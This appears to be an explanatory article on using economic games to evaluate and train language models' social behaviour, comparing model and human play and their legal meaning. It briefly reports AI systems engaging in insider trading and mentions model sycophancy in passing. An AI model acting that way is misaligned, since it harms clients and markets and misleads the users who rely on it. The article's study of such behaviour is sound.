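# Economic games as training and test environments for the social behaviour of language models

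## What are these games, and why have language models play them?

An economic game is a small, fully specified situation in which two or more players make choices and each player's earnings depend on everyone's choices. For more than half a century, economists and psychologists have run these games with human volunteers, mostly to find out how people treat one another when their interests conflict. More recently, researchers have run them with large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They use the games first to measure how a model treats another player, and then to train the model to behave differently. Three two-player games recur in this research: the prisoner's dilemma, the trust game and the ultimatum game.

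In each game, a player receives a number of points, called the payoff, which an experimenter can convert into money. Four payoffs describe all three games. Their names come from the prisoner's dilemma, where they rank from highest to lowest as T (temptation), R (reward), P (punishment) and S (the sucker's payoff). The shorthand 90/65/25/10 means T = 90, R = 65, P = 25 and S = 10. The payoffs in the worked cases below come from *Estimating Social Preferences and Kantian Morality in Strategic Interactions* (van Leeuwen and Alger, 2023), in which 136 people played eighteen such games in a laboratory at Tilburg University in the Netherlands.

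### The prisoner's dilemma

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) traces the game to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation, who in early 1950 persuaded two colleagues to play it a hundred times in a row. The mathematician Albert Tucker later supplied the story, in which police hold two suspects in separate cells. Each can stay silent, which counts as cooperating with the other suspect, or testify, which counts as defecting.

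Each player gets R if both cooperate and P if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets T and the cooperator gets S. When they choose at the same time, defecting gives a player more whatever the other does, because T is greater than R and P is greater than S. So two players who each follow their own interest end up with P, although both would have preferred R.

Van Leeuwen and Alger use a sequential version, in which one player cooperates or defects and the other sees this before choosing. We can predict what two purely self-interested players would do with payoffs of 90/65/25/10 by backward induction, which means reasoning from the last move to the first. If the first mover has cooperated, the second mover gets 65 for cooperating and 90 for defecting, and so defects. If the first mover has defected, the second mover gets 10 for cooperating and 25 for defecting, and so also defects.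 The first mover can foresee this and expects 10 from cooperating and 25 from defecting, so the first mover defects too. Each player gets 25, although each would have got 65 if both had cooperated.

### The trust game

Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe (1995), in *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, studied trust between strangers with what they called an investment game. Both players started with $10. The first could send any part of it to the anonymous second player, the experimenters tripled whatever was sent, and the second player decided how much to return. A self-interested second player returns nothing, so a self-interested first player should send nothing. Yet 30 of the 32 first players sent money, $5.16 on average, according to the summary in EconPort's *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*. On average, they got back about 50 cents less than they had sent. Of the 28 second players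 whose partner had sent more than a dollar, twelve returned a dollar or nothing, and another twelve returned more than their partner had sent.

Van Leeuwen and Alger use a simplified trust game with two yes-or-no choices. If the investor doesn't invest, the game ends and each player gets P. If the investor does, the other player, the trustee, can either give back, so that each gets R, or keep everything, so that the trustee gets T and the investor gets S.

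In a trust game with payoffs of 80/50/30/20, both players get 30 points if the investor doesn't invest. Investing raises the total from 60 to 100, which the trustee can either split evenly or divide 80/20 in its own favour. A self-interested trustee takes the 80, so an investor who expects this keeps the safe 30. The trustee then also gets 30, instead of the 50 it would have had if the investor had trusted it and it had shared. Only the trustee can exploit the other player, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma either player can.

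### The ultimatum game

Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze (1982) ran the first experiment with the ultimatum game, reported in *An experimental analysis of ultimatum bargaining*. A proposer suggests how to divide a sum of money, and the responder can accept, or reject and leave both with nothing. A self-interested responder would accept any positive amount, so the proposer should offer the smallest one possible. But seven of the 21 proposers offered exactly half, and the mean offer was 37%, according to Falk's *Experimental and behavioral economics*. Güth and Kocher (2013) surveyed later work in *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments* and found a similar pattern. Average offers are around 40 to 50% of the sum, and acceptance falls quickly towards zero once offers drop below 20%.

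In the reduced version, the proposer chooses between an equal and an unequal split. An equal split gives each player R and ends the game. If the proposer chooses an unequal split, the responder can accept or reject it. Accepting gives T to the proposer and P to the responder, while rejecting gives each player S. When T, R, P and S are 80, 50, 20 and 10, a self-interested responder accepts, because 20 is more than 10. The proposer therefore prefers the unequal split, which earns 80 points instead of 50.

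When both players in this game are selfish, the total stays the same, since 80 and 20 add up to the same 100 as 50 and 50. Only a rejection reduces it, to 20. This is why the game interested economists so much. Someone who cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma may simply want the larger total, but Güth and Kocher point out that this motive can't explain why a responder rejects a positive offer, because rejecting it destroys money.

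### Strategy, belief and equilibrium

In game theory, a strategy is a full plan, with a choice for every point at which the player might have to make one. A player who might be assigned either role in the sequential prisoner's dilemma has three such points: moving first, moving second after cooperation, and moving second after defection. With two options at each point, the player has eight possible strategies. The trust game and the ultimatum game each have two decision points and so four strategies.

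A belief is a player's estimate of how likely the other player is to take each action. Given a belief, the best response is the strategy with the highest expected payoff, which is the average of the possible payoffs, each weighted by its probability (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Game Theory*). The best response to a belief can differ from the result of backward induction. Suppose the first mover at 90/65/25/10 believes that half of all second movers repay cooperation and that none cooperate after a defection. Cooperating then has an expected payoff of 0.5 × 65 + 0.5 × 10 = 37.5, against 25 for defecting, so even a completely selfish player should cooperate. The same is true whenever the player expects more than about 27% of second movers to repay cooperation.

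A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, such that no player can gain by changing only their own. In the prisoner's dilemma with simultaneous moves, the only Nash equilibrium is mutual defection. The ultimatum game at 80/50/20/10 has two equilibria in which nobody randomises. The first is the outcome of backward induction. In the second, the responder plans to reject any unequal split, so the proposer offers the equal one, because an unequal offer would earn 10 points instead of 80. The responder loses no points by planning to reject, since the proposer never makes the unequal offer. Backward induction rules out the second equilibrium because a self-interested responder who actually received the unequal offer would take the 20 points.

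All of this concerns one-shot play, in which two players meet once. *Game Theory* (Turocy and von Stengel, 2003) explains that cooperation can be rational in a repeated prisoner's dilemma when the fear of future punishment outweighs the gain from defecting today. Suppose two players choose simultaneously with payoffs of 90/65/25/10, and each cooperates until the other defects, then defects in every later round. Let d be the probability that another round follows. Continued cooperation is worth 65/(1 − d) in expectation, while defecting now is worth 90 + 25d/(1 − d). Cooperation is at least as good whenever d is 25/65 or more, about 38%. This argument fails if the players know which round is last, at least for players who reason all the way back. Defection is best in the final round whatever happened earlier, so the players have no reason to cooperate in the round before it, and the same reasoning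 applies back to the first round.

### How people play

Van Leeuwen and Alger used six sets of payoffs for each game and gave the actions neutral labels, so that no option sounded kind or greedy. Each person chose an action at every decision point in both roles, a procedure called the strategy method, and then estimated what the others would do. The experimenters then drew one game at random, paired people up, assigned the roles and paid them according to their choices, at 17 eurocents a point. They also drew a second game at random and paid people for accurate estimates in that game.

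The method reveals choices that ordinary play might never reach, such as what a trustee would have done if the investor had trusted them. Van Leeuwen and Alger needed this information to find out whether people judge a strategy partly by what it would earn if the other player used it too, which requires knowing each person's plan for both roles.

| Choice | Rate at the payoffs worked through above | Average rate over six payoff sets | Average belief about others |
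|---|---|---|---|
| Dilemma: first mover cooperates | 29% | 30% | 33% |
| Dilemma: second mover cooperates after cooperation | 31% | 31% | 28% |
| Dilemma: second mover cooperates after defection | 3% | 6% | 11% |
| Trust game: investor invests | 44% | 44% | 42% |
| Trust game: trustee gives back | 27% | 33% | 28% |
| Ultimatum game: proposer offers the equal split | 60% | 51% | 50% |
| Ultimatum game: responder accepts the unequal split | 88% | 91% | 83% |

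These rates cover all 136 participants. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (Lu, Dhanda and colleagues, 2026) reprints them as averages over 112 people, but that is the size of the smaller sample van Leeuwen and Alger kept for their main estimates of individual preferences.

If players were purely self-interested and reasoned by backward induction, every row for the worked cases would be zero except the last, which would be 100%. People clearly depart from this prediction, but their departures are not necessarily generous. A first mover in the dilemma, for example, may cooperate out of self-interest. With payoffs of 90/65/25/10 and second movers who behaved as in the table, cooperating was worth about 27.05 points on average and defecting about 26.95, so a selfish player with accurate beliefs would have cooperated.

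The trustee is a cleaner case, because nobody moves afterwards and beliefs drop out. The 27% who gave back at 80/50/30/20 each passed up 30 points. Equal offers in the ultimatum game also look costly. Given how often responders accepted, the unequal split at 80/50/20/10 was worth about 72 points to a proposer, and it would still have been worth about 65 at the 79% acceptance rate that participants expected on average. Yet 60% chose the equal split and its 50 points. Fear of rejection may have moved some of them, but it is hard to see it accounting for so many. (Responders were also far more willing to take a fifth of the total than in the usual experiments, possibly because everyone had an even chance of being the proposer.)

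People also changed their choices when the payoffs changed, and this payoff sensitivity is as informative as the averages. When the trust game moved from 80/50/30/20 to 90/50/30/10, which made betrayal more tempting for the second mover and worse for the investor, investment fell from 44% to 18%. In the dilemma, 15% of second movers reciprocated cooperation at 90/45/15/10, where doing so halved their payoff, and 50% did at 80/75/30/20, where it reduced their payoff by only five points.

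### Two ways to train a model on a game

A language model's behaviour depends on its parameters, a very large set of internal numbers that training adjusts. In supervised fine-tuning, a developer trains an existing model further on example prompts paired with desired answers, to make those answers more probable. An example built from the trust game could state the payoffs 80/50/30/20, describe both roles, and give "do not invest; keep" as the desired answer. Someone has to choose the desired answers before training. Lu and colleagues compute them from a utility function, a formula that scores outcomes the way a chosen type of player would value them, and train on the results.

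In reinforcement learning, the model makes a move, a program calculates a numerical reward, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to make moves with higher rewards more likely, so nobody has to supply an example of the right move. Chatbot developers have long used a form of this in which a separate reward model scores responses by predicting which ones human evaluators would prefer. In a game, the reward can come directly from the payoffs or from a rule, such as one that deducts points for defecting against a cooperator. One round of training, from the start of the game to the reward, is called an episode. The choice of opponent matters a good deal, because a model that is rewarded only for its own payoffs and always meets unconditional cooperators will score highest by defecting every time.

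### Why games suit language models

Chen, Hansen and Lu, in *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics*, argue for using games to measure a model and then to train it, and they also propose games as tests for legal concerns such as fiduciary honesty. Games are attractive partly because they allow only a few actions, so a researcher can count choices without having to judge whether a long reply was fair or considerate. The payoffs are known, which is rarely true in ordinary conversation, and they are easy to vary, which helps researchers tell whether a model is responding to incentives or habitually giving the cooperative-sounding answer.

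Researchers can also compare a model's choices with decades of human results. Lu and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the same eighteen games that van Leeuwen and Alger had given people in Tilburg, and found that it played quite differently. The comparison is inexact because van Leeuwen and Alger paid their participants an average of €18.80 for about an hour, whereas GPT-4o played for points with a hypothetical value of 50 cents each. Raising that value to $5,000 did not change its choices.

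## Which legal concerns is each game said to stand for?

Chen and colleagues match six legal or policy concerns with games that an evaluator could run on a model before anyone relies on it for consequential decisions.

| Legal or policy concern | Game | What the evaluator would measure |
|---|---|---|
| Fiduciary honesty | Trust game | Whether the trustee returns what the investor handed over, as the temptation to keep it changes |
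| Distributive fairness | Ultimatum or dictator game | How choices respond to the player's role, to inequality and to the risk of rejection |
| Cooperation | Prisoner's dilemma or public goods game | Conditional cooperation, free riding, and whether actions fit beliefs |
| Competition | Repeated price setting | Whether prices drift towards competitive, monopoly or collusive levels |
| Resource governance | Common-pool resource game | Overuse, sustainability and the response to depletion |
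| Public administration | Allocation and queueing games | Whether the model applies rules consistently across identities and claims |

A dictator game is an ultimatum game without the right to reject. One player divides the money and the other has to take what is left. In a public goods game, members of a group pay into a common fund, which grows and then pays out equally to all members, including those who put in nothing.

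In competition games, rival sellers set prices over many rounds. In common-pool games, several users draw on a shared stock, such as a fishery, that runs down if they take too much. In allocation and queueing games, the model acts as an official who decides who gets a benefit or who goes first.

Chen and colleagues propose the pairings in the table but don't report checking them against legal outcomes, such as whether models that return more in trust games also commit fewer breaches of duty when they manage a client's money. They also don't argue for each pairing separately, and some pairings fit the law much better than others.

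### The trust game and fiduciary duty

A fiduciary is someone entrusted with another person's affairs, such as a trustee, company director, lawyer or investment adviser. Fiduciaries generally owe that person a duty of loyalty, to put the person's interests ahead of their own, and a duty of care, to do the job competently. They also have to disclose important facts, especially their own conflicts of interest.

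In Harvard Magazine's *Games of Trust and Betrayal*, the behavioural economist Iris Bohnet describes trust in terms of principals and agents. An agent acts on a principal's behalf, but the two may have different incentives and information. The trust game resembles this relationship because the investor can't control what the trustee does.

Legal scholars drew on experiments with economic games long before anyone tried them on language models. In *Trust, Trustworthiness, and the Behavioral Foundations of Corporate Law*, Blair and Stout (2001) observe that lawsuits and market pressure are imperfect ways of controlling behaviour inside a firm. They argue that people in firms often cooperate because they have internalised trust and trustworthiness, citing four decades of experiments with social dilemmas, the family of games that includes the prisoner's dilemma. On their account, judges' opinions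 influence directors partly by changing what directors want to do, not only by threatening liability. They also think the evidence counts against letting directors contract out of the duty of loyalty.

If Blair and Stout are right that fiduciary law depends on a disposition to honour trust, it makes sense to measure that disposition. But they also conclude that trust between people depends more on social context than on payoffs, and that experimenters can produce nearly universal trust or almost none by changing what players believe about each other. The test in the table, however, varies the temptation, which is a payoff. If models resemble people in this respect, an evaluator might learn more by keeping the payoffs fixed and moving the game from an abstract setting to, say, a pension fund. Chen and colleagues also suggest varying the framing and the institutional setting, but as a way to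 stop developers from gaming the tests.

A more basic difference is that a player in a trust game is free to keep everything. At payoffs of 80/50/30/20, 73% of the participants in Tilburg did so. A real trustee who did this with a client's savings could expect a lawsuit and perhaps a prosecution. Courts commonly make disloyal fiduciaries hand over their profit. If a court moved the extra 30 points from the trustee to the investor, both players would have 50, and the trustee would have gained nothing by keeping the money.

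Even a trustee who gives points back might not satisfy the law. In this game the investment raises the total by 40 points, and a trustee who gives back keeps half of that gain. A fund manager who kept half the gain without the client's agreement would normally be in breach, even if the split looked fair. The trustee in the game is closer to a business partner than to a fiduciary, because a fiduciary may take an agreed fee but otherwise has no claim on the money.

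The duties of care and disclosure have almost no counterpart in the game. In *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries*, Nay (2023) gives the example of a lawsuit over a retirement plan that M&T Bank sponsored for its employees. The plaintiffs alleged that the bank had offered its own higher-cost funds when cheaper but otherwise nearly identical alternatives were available, and that it had failed to monitor the plan's investments. These complaints concern a conflict of interest and poor supervision rather than someone simply pocketing the savings, and the employees may not have noticed either problem for years.

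In the trust game, by contrast, the investment grows by a fixed amount, so the trustee can't manage it carelessly. Both players know the payoffs, so the trustee has nothing to disclose. An evaluator could add some of what is missing. For example, only the trustee might see how much the investment has grown, and have to report the figure to the investor. Or the trustee might choose between two investments, one of which pays it a hidden commission.

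### Whom does the model act for?

Players in these games own the points they earn. But a model used commercially is usually spending or earning someone else's money, which can reverse the legal meaning of a move.

When a model plays the trustee in the 80/50/30/20 trust game, whether it should give back depends on who its client is and what the client owes, even though the payoffs are the same. If the investor is the client, giving back is the loyal choice. The client could instead be a company in the trustee's position that has received a payment from a stranger and uses the model to decide whether to send part of it back. Giving back then leaves the client 30 points worse off. If the company owes the stranger a refund, the model should pay it. If the company owes nothing and hasn't authorised gestures of goodwill, a model that gives back is being generous with its client's money and may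 be in breach of its duty.

The same problem arises in the ultimatum game. With payoffs of 80/50/20/10 and responders who accept as often as people did in Tilburg, a proposer gives up about 22 points on average by offering the equal split instead of the unequal one. People are free to do that with their own money, but an agent negotiating for a seller would have to justify giving away that much without asking. An agent for the responder who rejected the unequal split would leave the client with 10 points instead of 20, and most clients would want to be told before their agent turned down money on principle.

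Lawyers deal with this by first asking what role someone has. In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) point out that a lawyer has to work out what she owes to her client, her firm and the legal system, and then avoid conflicts between these duties. They expect the rules for a model that buys goods for consumers to differ from those for one that works inside a large company or a government agency. They describe proposals for a fiduciary duty requiring AI systems to serve their users' best interests strictly, but without wrongdoing. They also note that the law sometimes obliges an agent to ask its principal for clarification, a move that none of these games allows.

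Chen and colleagues recognise part of the problem. They suggest that different domains may need different profiles, and that a safety board might require fiduciary agents to pass variants of the trust game. But an investment adviser owes loyalty to the client whose savings it manages, and may bargain hard on that client's behalf with the people who sell it shares. A single profile for the whole domain would not distinguish these roles. It would be better to name the client in the instructions and run the same payoffs with the client on each side of the game in turn. A model that gave back at the same rate in both cases might be kind, but it would not be showing particular loyalty to the client.

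### The ultimatum game and fair prices

Contract law mostly leaves the parties to divide the gains from a deal as they please. Suppose that a homeowner would sell for anything above $200,000 and a buyer would pay up to $300,000. At a price of $280,000 the seller gets 80% of the gain, much like a proposer who makes the unequal offer at 80/50/20/10, and a court would have no reason to interfere. (Courts do divide a pot in some situations, for example when a couple divorces, and the game is a closer model of those.)

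American courts can refuse to enforce an unconscionable contract, but they usually look for both very one-sided terms and a fault in how the parties reached the deal, such as one party having no real choice or the other burying important terms in small print. But in the ultimatum game, the responder sees the whole offer and can turn it down. The duty of good faith isn't a close match either, because in American law it mainly governs how people carry out and enforce a contract they have already made, and the game ends when the responder accepts.

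The laws most closely related to the game are those about prices. *A Behavioral Approach to Law and Economics* (Jolls, Sunstein and Thaler, 1998) uses the game to help explain some American laws that tend to puzzle economists because they block deals that both sides want. Many states capped interest on consumer loans, many that had recently experienced natural disasters banned price gouging during emergencies, and roughly half banned reselling tickets far above their face price.

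Jolls and colleagues argue that people call a deal unfair when it departs a long way from a "reference transaction", the benchmark for that kind of dealing, and that legislators seeking re-election respond to this feeling. When two strangers divide money that neither has a better claim to, the benchmark is something like an equal split. When a customer buys from a firm, it is the usual terms for the item. The theory therefore predicts bans only on prices far from the usual ones. They offer this to explain why the laws exist, and say explicitly that they are not defending them.

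A price can therefore be far from the benchmark even when the buyer gets most of the gain. Suppose a generator costs a shop $400 and normally sells for $500. After a hurricane, the shop charges $1,500 to a customer who would have paid $10,000 to keep a medical device running. The shop's gain is $1,100 out of a total of $9,600, or about 11%. This is a very generous offer by the standard of the ultimatum game, but it may well be illegal in a state with a price-gouging law.

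The benchmark can also change when the amounts stay the same. Jolls and colleagues ran an ultimatum game over $10 with students. When the experimenter supplied the money, the lowest offer the students said they would accept averaged $1.94. When each student had paid in $5 beforehand, that average rose to between $3.21 and $3.73 in the three groups tested. An evaluator who marks a model down for departing from an equal split assumes that both sides have an equal claim, which is often untrue in business.

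For this row, the table lists sensitivity to role, inequality and the risk of rejection. Chen and colleagues also include the dictator game, which helps because fear of rejection can't explain a generous offer there. Jolls and colleagues cite anonymous dictator experiments in which players typically gave no more than 10%, and over 60% of them gave nothing. Comparing a model's offers in the two games would show how much of its fairness depends on the other player's power to refuse.

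That is worth knowing, but it concerns public opinion more than law. Jolls and colleagues describe a survey in which nearly three-quarters of respondents thought it unfair for a shop to auction its last Cabbage Patch doll in the week before Christmas. No law forbade such an auction, and Jolls and colleagues saw no need for such a law because shops rarely hold these auctions. A model that ran the auction would break no rule but would probably annoy many customers.

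### The prisoner's dilemma and contracts

In a prisoner's dilemma, both players would gain if they could bind themselves to cooperate, and contracts exist largely to let people do this. According to EBSCO's *Contract Theory*, the law-and-economics scholars Cooter and Ulen say that one purpose of contract law is "converting games with noncooperative solutions into games with cooperative solutions".

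It does this by changing the payoffs. Suppose that two firms promise each other to cooperate. Each gets 65 points if both cooperate and 25 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 90 and the other gets 10. A firm that defects alone therefore gains 25 points by breaking its promise, but if it has to pay the other firm more than 25 in damages, it ends up worse off than if it had cooperated. The usual damages for breach of contract put the victim where it would have been if the other side had performed. Here the defector would owe 55 points, which raises the victim from 10 to 65. The table below assumes that neither firm pays if both break the promise, and it leaves out legal costs.

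| Damages a lone defector must pay | Lone defector ends with | Betrayed cooperator ends with | Best choice if the other cooperates | Best choice if the other defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 10 | Defect | Defect |
| 20 | 70 | 30 | Defect | Cooperate |
| 30 | 60 | 40 | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| 55 | 35 | 65 | Cooperate | Cooperate |

With damages of 30 or 55 points, even a completely selfish firm keeps its promise, whatever it expects the other firm to do. In practice, victims don't always sue or win. If damages are 55 points and the victim recovers them with probability q, a defector expects to pay 55q, which is more than 25 only when q is above about 45%.

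The ordinary prisoner's dilemma tests how a model behaves when the law is absent or too weak to matter, as when the sum is too small to sue over or the breach is too hard to prove. But most commercial promises have some legal force, so an evaluator who wants to know whether a model will honour them should include the damages in the payoffs. A model that cooperated more as damages rose from 0 to 55 would be responding to the law as a self-interested firm would. If it cooperated at the same rate throughout, it might be trustworthy, or it might be overlooking the payoffs.

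In the row with damages of 20, the game becomes Hawk-Dove, also called chicken. Each firm prefers to defect if the other cooperates and to cooperate if the other defects, and mutual defection is the worst result for both. The game has two equilibria in which neither firm randomises. A different firm defects in each while the other cooperates, and the payoffs alone don't determine which equilibrium the firms will reach.

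McAdams (2008), in *Beyond the Prisoner's Dilemma*, complains that legal scholars have neglected games like this one. An August 2008 search of a legal journal database returned 3,051 documents mentioning the prisoner's dilemma. McAdams calls legal scholars "nearly obsessed" with it and compares their focus on it to using mathematics only for odd numbers between twelve and two hundred.

McAdams thinks the prisoner's dilemma is attractive because of two unusual features. The one-shot version has a single equilibrium, so it gives a definite prediction, and it has an uncontroversial legal solution, because a penalty for defecting makes everyone better off. Most conflicts lack these features. Coordination games, which include Hawk-Dove, have several equilibria, and the players often disagree about which is best. History and culture then influence what people do, and the law can too, just by drawing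 everyone's attention to one option. McAdams finds such problems in traffic rules, technical standards, property norms, bargaining and constitutional law.

This criticism also applies to the table. None of its six rows lists a coordination game, although Chen and colleagues mention coordination among the experiments that evaluators could borrow. Much lawful behaviour consists of following conventions that could have been different, such as which driver gives way, and a model's record in the prisoner's dilemma is weak evidence of whether it will follow such conventions.

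The row also assumes that cooperation is desirable. In the original story, the two suspects cooperate by keeping quiet about a crime, which the prosecutor wants to prevent. Rival sellers who cooperate to keep prices high may be breaking competition law. Whether the law favours cooperation depends largely on how that cooperation affects people outside the game, and a two-player game does not model those people.

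### Starting from the law instead

Other researchers have started from legal materials rather than games. In an early attempt in January 2023, Nay tested whether language models could predict how courts had judged people accused of breaching a fiduciary duty. A legal data company supplied more than 18,000 American court opinions from 2018 to 2022 that mentioned such a breach, and Nay kept the 1,000 that discussed it most. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 model then broke each opinion into steps. For each step, it described a situation and an action, and recorded the court's view of the action as positive, negative or unsure. After further filtering, just over 500 opinions remained, with a median of seven steps each.

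Nay then showed several models the situation and the action and asked them to predict the court's view. Guessing would have been right about half the time. The best performer, text-davinci-003, was right in 78% of cases, its predecessor text-davinci-002 in 73%, and a smaller model from 2020 in 27%. These models are long out of date. Text-davinci-003 had also written the labels, which may have raised its score. In the M&T Bank example, some labels appear to rest on the plaintiffs' allegations, so a negative label doesn't always mean that a court found a breach.

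Nay called the work a first step and said that being a fiduciary involves much more than passing such a test. A model might predict every ruling correctly and still take a hidden commission. The trust game has the opposite weakness, because it gives the model a reason to misbehave but no legal duty to breach.

In January 2026, Kolt and colleagues set out a much broader programme, which they call legal alignment. It has three parts: training AI systems to comply with the content of legal rules, borrowing methods of legal interpretation for situations the rules don't clearly cover, and using legal structures, such as agency law, as models for the relationship between an AI system and the people it serves. Legal alignment concerns how the system itself behaves, even where the law doesn't formally apply to it. They distinguish this from regulation, which places duties on the companies that build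 and use AI.

Kolt and colleagues note that most existing legal evaluations measure how well a model performs legal work, such as answering bar exam questions, and not whether it obeys the law while doing something else. They propose giving a model a realistic task and having lawyers or a benchmark check its conduct, for example whether it makes fraudulent claims when writing an advertisement or infringes copyright when building a website. Such tests could detect insider trading, which they say some AI systems have already engaged in. A model's record in the prisoner's dilemma would be a poor guide to whether it would do this, because insider trading is wrong for its use of confidential information, and the game contains none.

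Starting from the law settles some questions that a game leaves to the researcher. In a democracy, legislators and courts have already argued about how much a lender may charge or what a trustee must disclose, and the public has had some say. Someone who trains a model on a utility function has to choose how much weight to give the other player. Kolt and colleagues admit that the law raises its own difficulties. A developer has to decide which country's rules apply, and the rules can differ even within one country. For example, only some American states had price-gouging laws when Jolls and colleagues wrote. Concepts such as criminal intent don't transfer easily to software. Some laws are unjust, and much that matters isn't covered by law. They therefore regard legal compliance as a minimum standard for good behaviour.

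### Can the games still be useful?

Chen and colleagues could concede most of these objections. They describe the existing games as a starting point and "not a complete map of high-stakes AI deployment". Their best reply is that games measure dispositions and were not meant to measure legal compliance. An evaluator wants to know what a model does when honesty or fairness would leave it worse off, and can't learn that from a legal exam or a developer's published principles. They also point to antitrust law, where terms such as "market power" were important but vague a century ago and economists later found ways to measure them.

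This is a reasonable defence, particularly because a test of compliance can only cover the rules that someone thought to include. Dispositions matter most where no law applies or where nobody is likely to find out. The argument is strongest for the trust game, which at least lets the model profit from another player's trust. It is weakest for the ultimatum game, because an uneven split is usually neither illegal nor a sign that something illegal is about to happen.

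But a disposition measured in a game is useful to a regulator only if it predicts conduct outside the games, as Chen and colleagues accept. Their tests used safety benchmarks, moral dilemmas and a pricing simulation, and none of them checked whether a model would look after a client's money. Evaluators could check the fiduciary row directly by having several models with different trust game scores each manage a simulated client's account, with opportunities to earn hidden commissions. Lawyers who hadn't seen the scores would then judge which models had breached their duties. If the models that gave back more in the game were no less likely to breach them, evaluators would have little reason to treat the game as a test of fiduciary honesty.

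## How do models play before any training on games?

Before any training on games, some language models cooperate most of the time and others almost never do. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. In most of the games, a model plays ten rounds, knows this in advance and sees all of both players' previous moves. Affonso labelled the options with neutral letters and shuffled both the letters and their order between trials, so that a habit of picking the first option wouldn't be mistaken for cooperation.

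In the games that test cooperation, which include four versions of the prisoner's dilemma, OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 did so 71.5% of the time.

| Model | Cooperation overall | After the other player cooperated | After the other player defected | In the final round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 92.8% | 4.5% | 56.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2% | 77.5% | 2.8% | 0% |
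| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% | under 2.7% |

Claude Opus 4.6 comes close to tit-for-tat, a strategy of cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. Google's Gemini 3 Pro plays in a similar way until the final round, when it always defects, as a self-interested player would. People typically cooperate in 10 to 20% of final rounds, far less often than Claude Opus 4.6 does. Affonso suggests that Anthropic's training may have made cooperation a goal in itself, but accepts that the model may not reason backwards from the final round.

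Overall cooperation rates should be compared with care because the models faced different opponents. Affonso ran nine of the most capable models only against fixed computer programs, such as one that always defects, and only once per combination. The cheaper models, including GPT-5 Nano, also played one another. A model that reciprocates will cooperate more with a cooperative opponent, so the choice of opponents could explain part of the gap in overall cooperation. Cooperation rates after a given move are a fairer comparison, and the gap after cooperation is even larger.

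Successive models from the same company may also play quite differently. Cooperation rose from 8.3% with Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% with Gemini 3 Flash, and fell from 50.3% with GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% with GPT-5 Nano. The OpenAI comparison covers only small models, though, and the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time.

Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026), in *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, found an abrupt change between two OpenAI models in the centipede game, where two players take turns to stop or pass. The pot starts at 40 points and grows by 40 each turn, and whoever stops takes three-quarters of it and leaves the rest to the other player. By backward induction, a self-interested player stops at once, even though the players then get only 30 and 10 points. In a version where passing to the end leads to an equal split, GPT-5.1 always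 passed, while GPT-5.4, released less than six months later, always stopped from the third turn on. Saponara and colleagues speculate that OpenAI may have been correcting sycophancy, a model's tendency to give users the answers they seem to want.

The models also took the comprehension test from the original human experiment. GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-5.4 Nano and Qwen3.5-9B had success rates below 23%, so their apparent strategies may partly be misreadings of the rules.

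Older models have a similar problem. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (De Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested two generations of models in 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against scripted opponents. As a check, it also tested them in the harmony game, where cooperation is the best choice for each player as well as for the pair. Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 almost always cooperated in the harmony game, but Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o did so less reliably. A model that defects in the harmony game gives up points and helps nobody, so its choices in the prisoner's dilemma are hard to interpret as selfish or kind.

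### GPT-4o on the Tilburg games

Lu and colleagues measured how GPT-4o played before they fine-tuned it. They used the August 2024 version and the eighteen Tilburg games.

Each test was a separate conversation with two messages. The first was the system prompt, which was adapted from the instructions given to people in Tilburg. The second described one game with one set of payoffs. The actions kept their neutral names, so in the dilemma player A chose LEFT or RIGHT and player B then chose between WEST and SOUTH or between NORTH and EAST.

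Like the people in Tilburg, GPT-4o had to give its choices in both roles and estimate the other participants' choices. It answered with a row of numbers at most 20 characters long, which left no room for written reasoning. Lu and colleagues ran the whole set 50 times, for a total of 900 conversations, and discarded the 3.2% of replies that broke the format. GPT-4o had no memory of earlier games. The 50 sessions are repeated draws from a single model, so they can't be treated as 50 participants with different characters.

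| Choice | People | GPT-4o | GPT-4o's estimate for others | o3-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dilemma: cooperates as first mover | 30% | 97% | 53% | 1% | 2% |
| Dilemma: cooperates after cooperation | 31% | 98% | 67% | 1% | 1% |
| Dilemma: cooperates after defection | 6% | 2% | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| Trust game: invests | 44% | 97% | 59% | 0% | 1% |
| Trust game: gives back | 33% | 95% | 64% | 0% | 0% |
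| Ultimatum game: offers the equal split | 51% | 96% | 61% | 2% | 1% |
| Ultimatum game: accepts the unequal split | 91% | 92% | 63% | 100% | 100% |

GPT-4o was far more cooperative than people and hardly reacted to the payoffs. In the trust game, a change in payoffs cut investment in Tilburg from 44% to 18%, while GPT-4o's rate went from 94% to 98%. With about 50 answers per game, this small rise could easily be chance. The clearest exception was the ultimatum game, where GPT-4o accepted the unequal split 96% of the time at 80/50/20/10, but only 54% at 85/50/15/10, where rejecting it meant giving up five points.

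Some models also cooperate about as often with changing partners as with a fixed one, unlike people. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), people cooperated 56.1% of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5% when their partners kept changing. A Qwen model cooperated in every round of both versions, and a Gemma model's cooperation fell only from 93% to 88%. A Phi model did the opposite of people, cooperating 28% of the time with a fixed partner and 50% with changing partners.

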